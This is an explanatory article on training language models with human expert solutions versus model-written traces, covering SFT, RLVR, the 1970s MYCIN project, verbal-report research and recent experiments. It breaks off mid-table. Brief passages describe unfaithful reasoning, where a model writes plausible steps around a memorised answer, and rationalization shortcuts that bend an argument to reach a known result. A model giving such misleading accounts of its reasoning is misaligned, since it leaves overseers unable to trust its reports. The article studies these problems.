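# Training AI models on human expert problem-solving strategies, and how reliable the resulting reasoning is

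## What does it mean to train a model on expert strategies?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. For reasoning tasks, much of that material comes directly or indirectly from people who are good at solving problems. Examples include mathematicians' worked solutions, medical diagnostic procedures, and a grader's marks on a proof. An expert strategy is a method that a skilled person uses to solve problems. It can be as general as working backward from the goal or as fixed as a hospital protocol. Developers hope that a model trained on such material will learn the method as well as the answers, solve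 new problems, and show steps that a person can check.

AI researchers tried to capture expert knowledge before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, they interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge into programs as rules. These projects faced a problem that remains today: experts can describe only part of what they do.

### The forms expert material takes

Someone who can solve the equation 2x + 6 = 20 might leave any of six kinds of record, and each requires the learner to work out something different.

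| Form | Example for 2x + 6 = 20 | What the learner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | "2x = 14, so x = 7." | Why the 6 goes first; anything the expert tried and dropped |
| Think-aloud record | "Could halve it all, x plus 3 is 10... or take off the 6. Seven. Fourteen and six, yes." | Steps too fast or habitual to reach words |
| Named heuristic | "Work backward: undo the last operation first." | How to apply it here, and when it is no help |
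| Professional procedure | "Subtract the constant, divide by the coefficient, substitute to check." | What to do when the problem does not fit |
| Bare actions | Calculator keys: 20 − 6 = ÷ 2 = | All of the reasons |
| Judgement of someone else's reasoning | On "2x = 26, so x = 13": the first step is wrong, the second follows from it | A correct solution |

Here, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides the search for a solution without guaranteeing one. The best-known collection is the mathematician George Pólya's advice to students.

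Datasets exist for most of these forms. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys the training of models on reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Some of the human material in the survey is a by-product of other work. Annotators highlighted the words that had led to their decisions or, in OpenAI's WebGPT project, left a log of their browser actions while they looked things up. Other projects asked people to write out their reasoning in full, which took more effort and, according to Chen and colleagues, produces better models. For a dataset called PRM800K, people judged mathematical solutions one step at a time. Training a model on such judgments is called process supervision.

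A prompt can also give a model a strategy without any training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)*, did this with a scheme from 1980s expert systems: abstract the data, match the abstraction to a list of known solutions, then refine the match. They report better results than other prompting methods on two tasks of inferring a rule from examples. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so the results concern what a model can do with a strategy in its prompt, not whether training could build the strategy in.

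The word "expert" itself needs watching. In research on imitation it means whatever produces the behaviour to copy, and in papers on language models that is very often a stronger AI model. A dataset of "expert trajectories" may contain no human work. The clearer name for such a model is a teacher model. (A "mixture of experts" is something else again, a network with specialised sub-networks inside it.)

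### Three ways to learn from one equation

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives the problem and an example solution and learns to predict that solution token by token. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the example's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here q is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the example, and p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to each token, given the problem and the example's earlier tokens. If the example is "2x = 14, so x = 7" and the model gives "14" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 2.30 at a probability of 0.1.

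This formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. A model inclined to begin with "x + 3 = 10" has a high loss because the example begins differently, even though both routes are valid. The word "so" also counts as much as the number 14. Since the model always continues from the example's earlier tokens, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes unless the example happens to contain some. Most developers put the trace before the answer so that the steps can help produce it. Some train small models to give the answer first and the explanation afterwards, which Chen and colleagues call "post-thinking". This is faster, but the explanation can't help the model find the answer.

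Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solution. The developer supplies the equation and a way to check the answer, here the number 7. The model writes several attempts, an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the better attempts more probable. GRPO, a common variant, weights each attempt by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts in eight reach 7, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

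This way of computing rewards has two weaknesses. First, an attempt that runs "2x = 20 − 6 = 16, and half of 16 is 7" earns the full reward even though it contains two errors that cancel. Chen and colleagues note that such rewards rest on the assumption that a right answer implies right reasoning, which is not guaranteed. Second, if all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. This is the main reason for wanting expert solutions to problems that a model cannot yet solve.

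Learning from a teacher model is usually SFT on solutions written by a stronger model instead of a person. For example, the teacher writes solutions to 2x + 6 = 20, a filter removes those that do not end in 7, and the student model trains on the rest with the loss above. The solution with two cancelling errors would also pass this filter. Developers use teacher models because human traces cost far more than human answers. Chen and colleagues cite work in which students matched or outperformed their teachers, but they warn that the traces carry the teacher's biases.

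Developers often use SFT first and then reinforcement learning. These methods use very different parts of a human expert's work. SFT on human solutions trains the model on the expert's own words, while RLVR or a teacher-model pipeline may use only the expert's final answer, such as the number 7.

### Why experts' accounts leave things out

Any method that uses an expert's words depends on how much of the expertise those words capture. The builders of expert systems were the first to face this problem. Stanford researchers developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge was written as if-then rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, reproduces a session in which a user entered one of these rules: if the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod, came from the blood and probably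 entered through the gastrointestinal tract, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, the user typed 9, and the program printed the rule back for approval.

Typing in rules was easy compared with getting them out of specialists. The builders called this a bottleneck, and it is now usually known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A "knowledge engineer", who understood the program but knew far less medicine than the specialist, worked as the go-between. The specialist proposed a rule, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases. They discussed whatever had broken, then the specialist tried new cases until something else went wrong, and the cycle began again. The builders suspected that the vocabulary experts use with a novice is too limited for expert-level problem solving. Some specialists also needed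 to see similar rules when writing a new one, mostly because they found it hard to put a number on their certainty in isolation. The builders had assumed that specialists could write each rule without looking at the others.

Even a correct rule could leave out the reasoning behind it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), William Clancey recalls that soon after joining the MYCIN project in 1975, he wrote an essay on why one very simple rule, about giving tetracycline to young children, was so difficult to understand. Doctors avoid giving them the drug because it stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this, unlike a reader who has only the rule, can also tell when to break it, for instance when no other drug would save the child. The gap became obvious when the project tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert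 System*, Clancey found that the order and choice of a rule's conditions reflected a diagnostic strategy that was not stated anywhere in the program. Clancey (1986) describes a successor, NEOMYCIN, which makes the diagnostic procedure explicit and keeps it separate from the facts about diseases.

Part of MYCIN's trouble was that the experts knew the reasons but the format had no place for them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had described a deeper limit in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starting from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. A formula from physics gives how sharply a cyclist must steer to stay upright at a given speed and tilt, but cyclists do not know it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. If much of mathematical or medical skill is tacit in this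 way, neither a better format nor a more patient interviewer will capture it.

Psychologists then argued over whether even what people can report about their thinking is true. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, held that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their view, people explain their actions by giving a plausible cause, and are right only when it happens to be the real one. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

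Their example from problem solving is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Asked where the idea came from, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be useless. Everyone who had seen the decoy credited it and denied that the real hint had played any part.

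Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that whether people report their thinking accurately depends on what the researcher asks and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it. If the researcher asks later, asks why, or asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's cases involved questions of this kind. Reports made during a task are much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also point out that in Maier's cord experiment, everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step did mention the hint. The decoy result fits their account less well, because those people reported the wrong hint, though the model allows for people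 filling a gap in memory by inference.

Nisbett and Wilson's paper is closer to Ericsson and Simon's than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *The debate over the validity of verbal reports*, which treats the two as typical of polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know the focus of their attention and often the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what Ericsson and Simon say a person can report. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some of their subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not rule out accurate reports from someone interrupted in the middle of the process. Ericsson and Simon admit that they can only speculate about what Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had attended to.

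Both accounts imply that a master's full method is hard to obtain. Ericsson and Simon argue that practice makes a process automatic, and an expert may then be unable to report steps that a beginner can still put into words. They compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides the intermediate stages. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud tend to leave out the information that led them directly to a move. A strong student may therefore give a fuller record of a method than a master does. Still, Ericsson and Simon insist that gaps in a report do not invalidate what it contains. This holds best for think-aloud records, and less well for most worked solutions, which people write afterwards for a reader, leaving out the dead ends.

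### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers use "reliable" for several properties of a trained model, and training can improve one while another stays put or gets worse. On the equation above, the properties come apart like this:

- The model gives 7 on a single attempt. This is ordinary accuracy.
- It still gives 7 when the question reads "twice a number plus six is twenty", and it copes equally well with 3x + 4 = 19. This is consistency across rewordings and small changes.
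- Its written steps are correct and follow from one another. This is trace validity, and the solution with two cancelling errors fails it.
- Its written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. This is faithfulness. A model could retrieve 7 from memory and write flawless algebra around it, much as the shoppers gave sensible reasons for choosing the stockings on the right. Chen and colleagues use "unfaithfulness" more narrowly, for a trace whose conclusion disagrees with the final answer.
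- Its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain. This is calibration.

The scores in research papers mostly concern the first property, and some do not measure even that. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, an expression that Lin and colleagues also use for the risk that every sampled line of thought is a dead end. Therefore

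$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that all k = 128 attempts fail is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.0014, so pass@128 is about 99.9%. But a user who asks only once has a 5% chance of getting a correct answer, and a user who collects all 128 answers still has to find the right one. Pass@k is useful where a dependable checker can identify correct answers, as with formal proofs. It also matters for RLVR, which needs at least one success to learn from. With eight attempts at 5% each, at least one succeeds about a third of the time.

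Two models with the same average pass@1 on a benchmark can have very different pass@128 scores. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of a thousand problems, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. A model that always solves fifty of those problems and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@128 is still 5%.

Maj@k is the accuracy of a majority vote over k attempts, the idea behind self-consistency. Unlike pass@k, it scores the single answer a user would get, and it can be well above or below pass@1. Suppose the right answer appears in 30% of attempts. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote over 128 attempts is almost always right. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, the vote picks it about nine times in ten.

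## Does copying experts' written solutions improve a model's reasoning?

In 2021, two new datasets gave researchers thousands of human-written solutions to train on. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems. Even the largest models did poorly on these simple problems. Fine-tuning on more solutions helped less than training a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of many attempts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, released 12,500 competition problems, each with a full solution. Accuracy was also low on these problems, and they judged that building bigger models would not be a practical way to raise it.

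Training on those human solutions adds little even with a newer model. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, on human solutions from MATH. The model solved 12% of the test problems before fine-tuning and at best 17% afterwards. It also scored 17% without fine-tuning when its prompt contained four worked examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 13% before fine-tuning and 19% with either fine-tuning or the worked examples.

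Meanwhile, developers began having models write the solutions. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) still used both the human explanations in MATH and correct solutions from a model. By 2025, open datasets such as s1K, Sky-T1 and OpenThoughts relied on traces from reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) makes the practical argument that strong teacher models already produce many well-formed traces, and that SFT on these alone makes smaller models competitive. But this doesn't show whether human solutions to the same problems would have worked as well.

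### The NVIDIA experiment

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared solutions written by people with solutions written by a model. The team, led by NVIDIA researchers, took 50 problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The volunteers who solved them had all competed in mathematics and were now students, professors or engineers. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote 512 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one per problem that ended in the right answer.

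They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set. This base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. They tested the resulting models on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two American competitions, the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) and the HMMT, with 64 attempts at each problem.

The human solutions went through four versions. In the first, the volunteers wrote out their thinking in detail, often more than a textbook would give, and were told not to copy the style of reasoning models. The second split each solution into phases with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach" and "But wait...", which marked a mistake or an obstacle. The third added a step that teachers use with students, trying some special cases or a much simpler problem first.

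By the fourth version, the team had noticed that people write up a solution after finding it and often put the conclusion before the steps that led there. In a model's trace, by contrast, the steps showing that angle A equals angle B and that B equals C might come before the conclusion that the triangle is equilateral. The team rearranged the human solutions into an order in which someone might have discovered the steps.

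| What Qwen2.5-32B trained on | Examples | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 (detailed thinking) | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 (marked phases) | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 (special cases first) | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 (order of discovery) | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4 after a model edited it, following instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
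| The same, with 20 QwQ traces as a guide | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| *No training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt* | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| *Comparison: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no further training* | – | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

All the human versions did far worse than the QwQ traces, and none of the three revisions did better than the first attempt. The main results don't include a score for Qwen2.5-32B without training or examples, so they don't show whether the human solutions harmed the model or just failed to help. The closest available figure is the 5.4% it scored with QwQ traces in its prompt, about the same as after training on version 1.

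Under majority voting, the model trained on version 1 nearly matched the 72B comparison model, which is more than twice its size. Its most common answer was right on 39 of the 256 problems, against about 41 for the larger model. On a single attempt, it was right less than half as often as the larger model, which suggests it could reach many of the same answers but not reliably.

### What made the model-written traces work

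Du and colleagues altered the QwQ traces and found that most changes made little difference. Training on fifty traces with wrong final answers gave a pass@1 of 21.2%, slightly better than training on correct ones. Removing the ten most frequent phrases like "but wait" gave 18.7%. Pass@1 stayed between 19% and 22% whether the problems were easy or hard, and whether there were fifty of them or ten with five solutions each. Longer traces helped a little, up to 23.3% at about 6,000 tokens. The shortest set still gave 19.7% with an average of 2,421 tokens, fewer than any of the four human versions before editing, so the human solutions did not fail because they were too short.

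Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, had already run a larger experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the assistant version of the same model, on 4,618 correct QwQ traces and then on deliberately damaged copies. These are their average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
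| Intact traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% |
| All exploratory steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores behind that figure average 54.2%.)

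Li and colleagues summarise this as "structure, not content". The model learned from traces full of wrong numbers as long as each step followed on from the one before. A model trained on shuffled steps often began its answers with "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

The slogan goes too far, though, because thoroughly bad reasoning does much more damage than small local errors. Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. Chandra and colleagues also had a model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. As these replaced correct solutions in the training data, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 8%. But a wrong final answer doesn't mean that the reasoning is worthless. The researchers read ten wrong-answer solutions by one model and found only minor faults in six. Of ten right-answer solutions by the same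 model, four had fundamental flaws. In one of these, the model counted the ways to choose four courses, counted some choices twice, and still got the correct total of 9.

The last row of the table matters most for experts' solutions. Removing the exploratory steps from QwQ's solutions left correct, detailed step-by-step explanations, much like those in a good textbook. The student did worse after training on them than with no training. Since a model wrote these explanations, human authorship can't be the only problem with polished solutions.

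### Testing the explanations

Du and colleagues suggest that people's solutions don't show how they found the answer, that having several authors with different styles made the data inconsistent, and that 50 examples may be too few to overcome this.

The result from Li and colleagues supports the first explanation. Version 4 of the human solutions put the steps in order of discovery and did not help, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. The volunteers had already solved the problems, and rearranging a finished solution cannot restore dead ends that nobody wrote down. Under Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining afterwards, all four versions were explanations, however informal they sounded.

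The evidence on mixed styles comes from the edited solutions. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, revised all of version 4, which made the writing more uniform, and pass@1 roughly doubled. The team credits the more consistent structure. Yet training on thousands of solutions from that same model, all in one style, got the student only to about 12%, so a uniform style may help but can't account for most of the gap. The editing also brought the text closer to what the student would write itself, since the editor and the student are both Qwen models, as is QwQ. The experiment's comparison of human and machine solutions is therefore also a comparison of solutions from outside and inside the student's model family.

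Chandra and colleagues think this closeness to the student's own writing is a large part of the explanation. They compared the human solutions in MATH with solutions from a larger Gemma model. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human text and 0.57 on the larger model's, so the human text was less like what it would have written. Its accuracy reached 17% after training on human solutions, 23% on the larger model's correct solutions, and 19% on those with wrong answers. On GSM8K, with 594 examples of each kind, it reached 40% with the wrong-answer solutions and 29% with the human ones. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions to MATH raised accuracy from 17% to 20%, which suggests that rewording experts' material can make it more useful. All these accuracies are the highest test scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance in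 every condition.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation either. The solutions that were wrong throughout had a starting loss of only 0.59 and did the most harm. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a similar puzzle when students were trained on verified traces from two teacher models that had solved the same problems. Students had a much lower training loss on DeepSeek-R1's traces than on those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on new problems because they had picked up DeepSeek-R1's habit of exploring redundant paths. Training on selected DeepSeek-R1 traces improved the average over five benchmarks by 3.6%.

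Sample size is the weakest explanation. Fifty QwQ traces were enough, and even 20 gave a pass@1 of 17.1%. Larger collections of conventional solutions have also done badly. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of exam and competition problems, and the model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. NuminaMath puts its solutions into a common step-by-step format, so this result is evidence more about short, finished solutions than about experts' own words. It doesn't show whether thousands of long, exploratory human solutions would succeed where 50 failed.

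The NVIDIA result also comes from only one base model, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 did not improve on the comparison model even with QwQ's traces. All the datasets used the same training settings, which may not suit every kind of text equally well. Every test problem had a single numerical answer. In medicine or law, where much of the difficulty is knowing the relevant facts and rules, human solutions could contribute something that 50 competition problems can't.

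### Experts' questions, models' reasoning

Two widely cited successes with small datasets do not show that copying expert solutions works. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult questions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, which substitutes the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise end its reasoning.

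People supplied many of the questions. The candidates included 182 from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics, which came with handwritten solutions to difficult proofs. But a Google Gemini model wrote the training text for every question, and an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of its solutions correct. The researchers accepted the errors because they wanted to capture a reasoning process. Choosing the questions well did matter. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of 36.7% on the AIME, while training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000.

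For LIMO, Ye and colleagues gathered official solutions, solutions written by human experts and AI specialists, and solutions generated by several models, then selected one for each of 817 problems. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. They also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality grades. Training on the best grade, which had well-explained steps and frequent checks, produced AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst, which only listed basic steps. They graded the reasoning without regard to its source, so the result doesn't show whether a top-grade human solution works as well as a model's.

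Both teams believe that such small datasets bring out an ability the model already has. LIMO provides some direct evidence for this. After training on the same 817 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% on the AIME, while an older model of the same size and architecture, with less mathematics in its original training, scored only 10.0%. On this view, a good trace prompts the student to reason at length and check its work using what it already knows, and contains little new mathematics. SFT on a few hundred solutions would then be a poor way to teach the student a method it has never seen.

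These scores are hard to compare across papers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without further training, scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 in the s1 paper, but 16.7% in tests by Li and colleagues and 16.5% in LIMO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### When an expert thinks aloud

The best evidence in favour of human material comes from an earlier study. Simonds, Lau and Bandi (2024), in *REL*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 100 solutions to old AIME problems that included brainstorming, false starts and checks. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 18.9%. When it was fine-tuned on official AIME solutions instead, it scored only 4% to 6%, even with 1,000 of them. The larger GPT-4o improved from 12.0% to 22.2% after fine-tuning on solutions that included this working.

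Each solution began as a software transcript of a solver talking while working. In one sample, the solver misreads "lilypads 1, 2, 3" as 123 lilypads, notices the mistake, then wonders whether the problem is a Markov chain and whether there is a simpler way. Such transcripts are close to the think-aloud records that Ericsson and Simon trusted most. The paper describes the solvers as graduate-level mathematics students, though according to a footnote, the first author was the annotator.

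GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, expanded the transcript with more brainstorming and checking. When the solver had gone wrong, a model received the official solution and wrote a passage in which the solver appears to discover the mistake. A person then joined the pieces and replaced shallow reflections with real checks.

No control separates those contributions. The official solutions are shorter, contain no exploration and involve no model, so any of these differences could explain their poor result. A better control would give the models the same problems, prompts and official solutions without the speech. Simonds and colleagues say that prompting without the human material mostly produced superficial reflection, but they don't report a score for training on that output.

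One observation supports using human examples. The trained models used strategies such as solving a simpler version of the problem only if the human examples had included them. Further rounds of training on model-written solutions added detail and checking, but no new strategies.

The test was also small. GPT-4o mini attempted each of 30 problems three times. After training, it answered correctly in 17 of the 90 attempts (18.9%), up from 6 before. As few as four problems could account for the whole gain.

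The conflict with the NVIDIA result is smaller than it seems. Du and colleagues got poor results from text that people had written, and better ones after a model edited it. Simonds and colleagues report no score for unedited transcripts. In early trials, they found that leaving human algebra mistakes in the text made the model's own algebra worse, so they removed them. The experiments differ most in their source material, since Simonds and colleagues started with live speech and Du and colleagues with written explanations. Testing whether that difference matters would require comparing the two kinds of material with the same student model and the same editing.

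### Models that already reason

Most of these experiments used 2024 models that did not write long reasoning traces before training. Many current models do, and fine-tuning them on finished expert solutions carries a further risk. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that small reasoning models can stop producing valid reasoning at all when developers fine-tune them on examples that have no trace. The study tests two remedies, adjusting the training loss to protect the trace and adding traces from a teacher model.

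Ordinary models show a milder form of the same problem. GPT-4o mini's answers became terser as Simonds and colleagues used more official AIME solutions. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short NuminaMath solutions, its average answer on a set of 500 MATH problems shrank from 684 tokens to 515, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.4%.

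## How can expert solutions be made learnable?

A model has the most to learn from problems it never solves, but neither of the usual training methods works well on them. RLVR gives no signal when every attempt fails. SFT on an expert's solution always gives a signal but often makes the model worse. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1 team's 1,000 difficult problems, using reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. The model's average score in competition mathematics fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. With RLVR alone on the same problems, it scored 24.5%.

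Several newer methods keep the expert's solution but change what the model does with it. A small example helps to compare them. Suppose the problem is to solve √(x + 6) = x, and the expert writes:

> Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0, so x = 3.

This is correct, but it skips a step. The quadratic has two roots, 3 and −2, and −2 does not solve the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2. A practised reader fills in the step without noticing. A model trained on the sentence as written practises jumping from a quadratic to one of its roots.

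### Expanding what the expert wrote

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, call such omissions didactic shortcuts because they suit a human reader. In one of their geometry examples, the expert never shows why angle AOM is acute. Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), first expands each human solution into in-distribution text, which is text that the student model would be likely to write itself.

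A frozen copy of the student does the expanding, with the expert's solution in its prompt. Mendes and colleagues call this copy the teacher, although it is no more capable than the student and has only the advantage of seeing the solution. The prompt tells it to work as if it were solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result, and never to mention the reference. For the equation above, a good expansion would be:

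> Squaring gives x + 6 = x², so x² − x − 6 = 0. This factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 3 or x = −2. Substituting x = 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, so 3 works. Substituting x = −2 gives √4 = 2, which is not −2, so −2 fails. The answer is 3.

On the competition problems in the study, the expanded traces were about four times as long as the human solutions.

Prompting was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. Qwen3, a reasoning model, kept citing the reference solution despite the instruction. It also corrected itself less often than usual because it already had the solution. For Qwen3, Mendes and colleagues therefore had the student and teacher write each trace together, a procedure they call mixed policy rollouts. The student, which sees only the problem, proposes each token. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least τ, it stays. Otherwise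 the teacher samples a replacement from its own distribution.

Suppose the trace has reached "x = 3 or x = −2" and the student proposes "Both" as the next word, as if to accept both roots. The teacher has the correct answer, 3 alone, and gives "Both" a probability of 0.05, so it draws another word, perhaps "Check". If the student had proposed "Check" and the teacher had given it 0.85, the student's word would have stayed.

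The researchers set the threshold τ to 0.8. At 0 the student would write everything, and near 1 the teacher writes almost everything. Thresholds of 0.99 and above gave more correct traces, but these again cited the reference. A threshold of 0.8 is high enough that the teacher also steps in wherever several continuations are reasonable, though it may then sample the same word the student would have. Because Qwen3's full traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the researchers cut each one off at 256. They judged this long enough to set out the expert's method, but it meant that Qwen3 trained mostly on the beginnings of solutions.

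### Discouraging forced derivations

Seeing the solution creates a new problem. A writer who knows the result can bend the argument to reach it:

> The roots are 3 and −2. Take the larger one, so x = 3.

The answer is right, but the reason given for it is wrong. The equation √(x + 6) = −x leads to the same quadratic, but its solution is −2, the smaller root, so a model that had learned to take the larger root would get it wrong. Mendes and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a rationalization shortcut. In one of their examples, the model drops the irrational part of a result to reach the known answer. Ordinary SFT would train the student on such a step just as it would on a valid one.

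DAIL counters this with a third copy of the model, the negative reference. This copy sees only the final answer and a list of numbers that a simple pattern-matching program has pulled out of the expert's solution. Here its prompt would say that the answer is 3 and that intermediate results might include 2, 6 and 0. With so little to go on, it tends to jump from number to number without justification. The student then trains to resemble the teacher and to differ from the negative reference:

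$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{T}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{NR}}\big)\right]$$

M_θ, M_T and M_NR are the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the negative reference give to each possible next token at position t of the expanded trace r. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The weight γ sets how much the second term counts. Mendes and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 on 100 validation problems and chose 0.1.

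The effect of the second term can be worked out for a single token. For γ below 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for each token v is

$$p(v) \propto p_{\mathrm{T}}(v)^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}\; p_{\mathrm{NR}}(v)^{-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

Suppose that after "The roots are 3 and −2", the teacher gives "Check" and "Take" 50% each, while the negative reference gives "Check" 10% and "Take" 90%. With γ = 0, the student would learn the teacher's even split. With γ = 0.1, the best value for "Check" is about 56%, so the loss shifts the probability of any one token only slightly. It also discourages a bad step only where the negative reference gives that step a higher probability than the teacher does, so it does nothing against a faulty argument to which both give the same probability.

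### What DAIL improved

People wrote all the solutions in the main experiments. The first dataset has 417 problems from the AIME competitions of 1985 to 2023, with solutions by members of the Art of Problem Solving community. The researchers kept only problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 32 attempts. The second dataset has 669 olympiad problems with proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. Standard RLVR cannot use the second dataset because a proof has no final answer to check.

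The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME set, then tested it on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, BeyondAIME (100 problems about as hard as the last five on an AIME paper) and IMO-AnswerBench (400 olympiad problems rewritten to have checkable answers). Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@128.

| Training | AIME 2024–25 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
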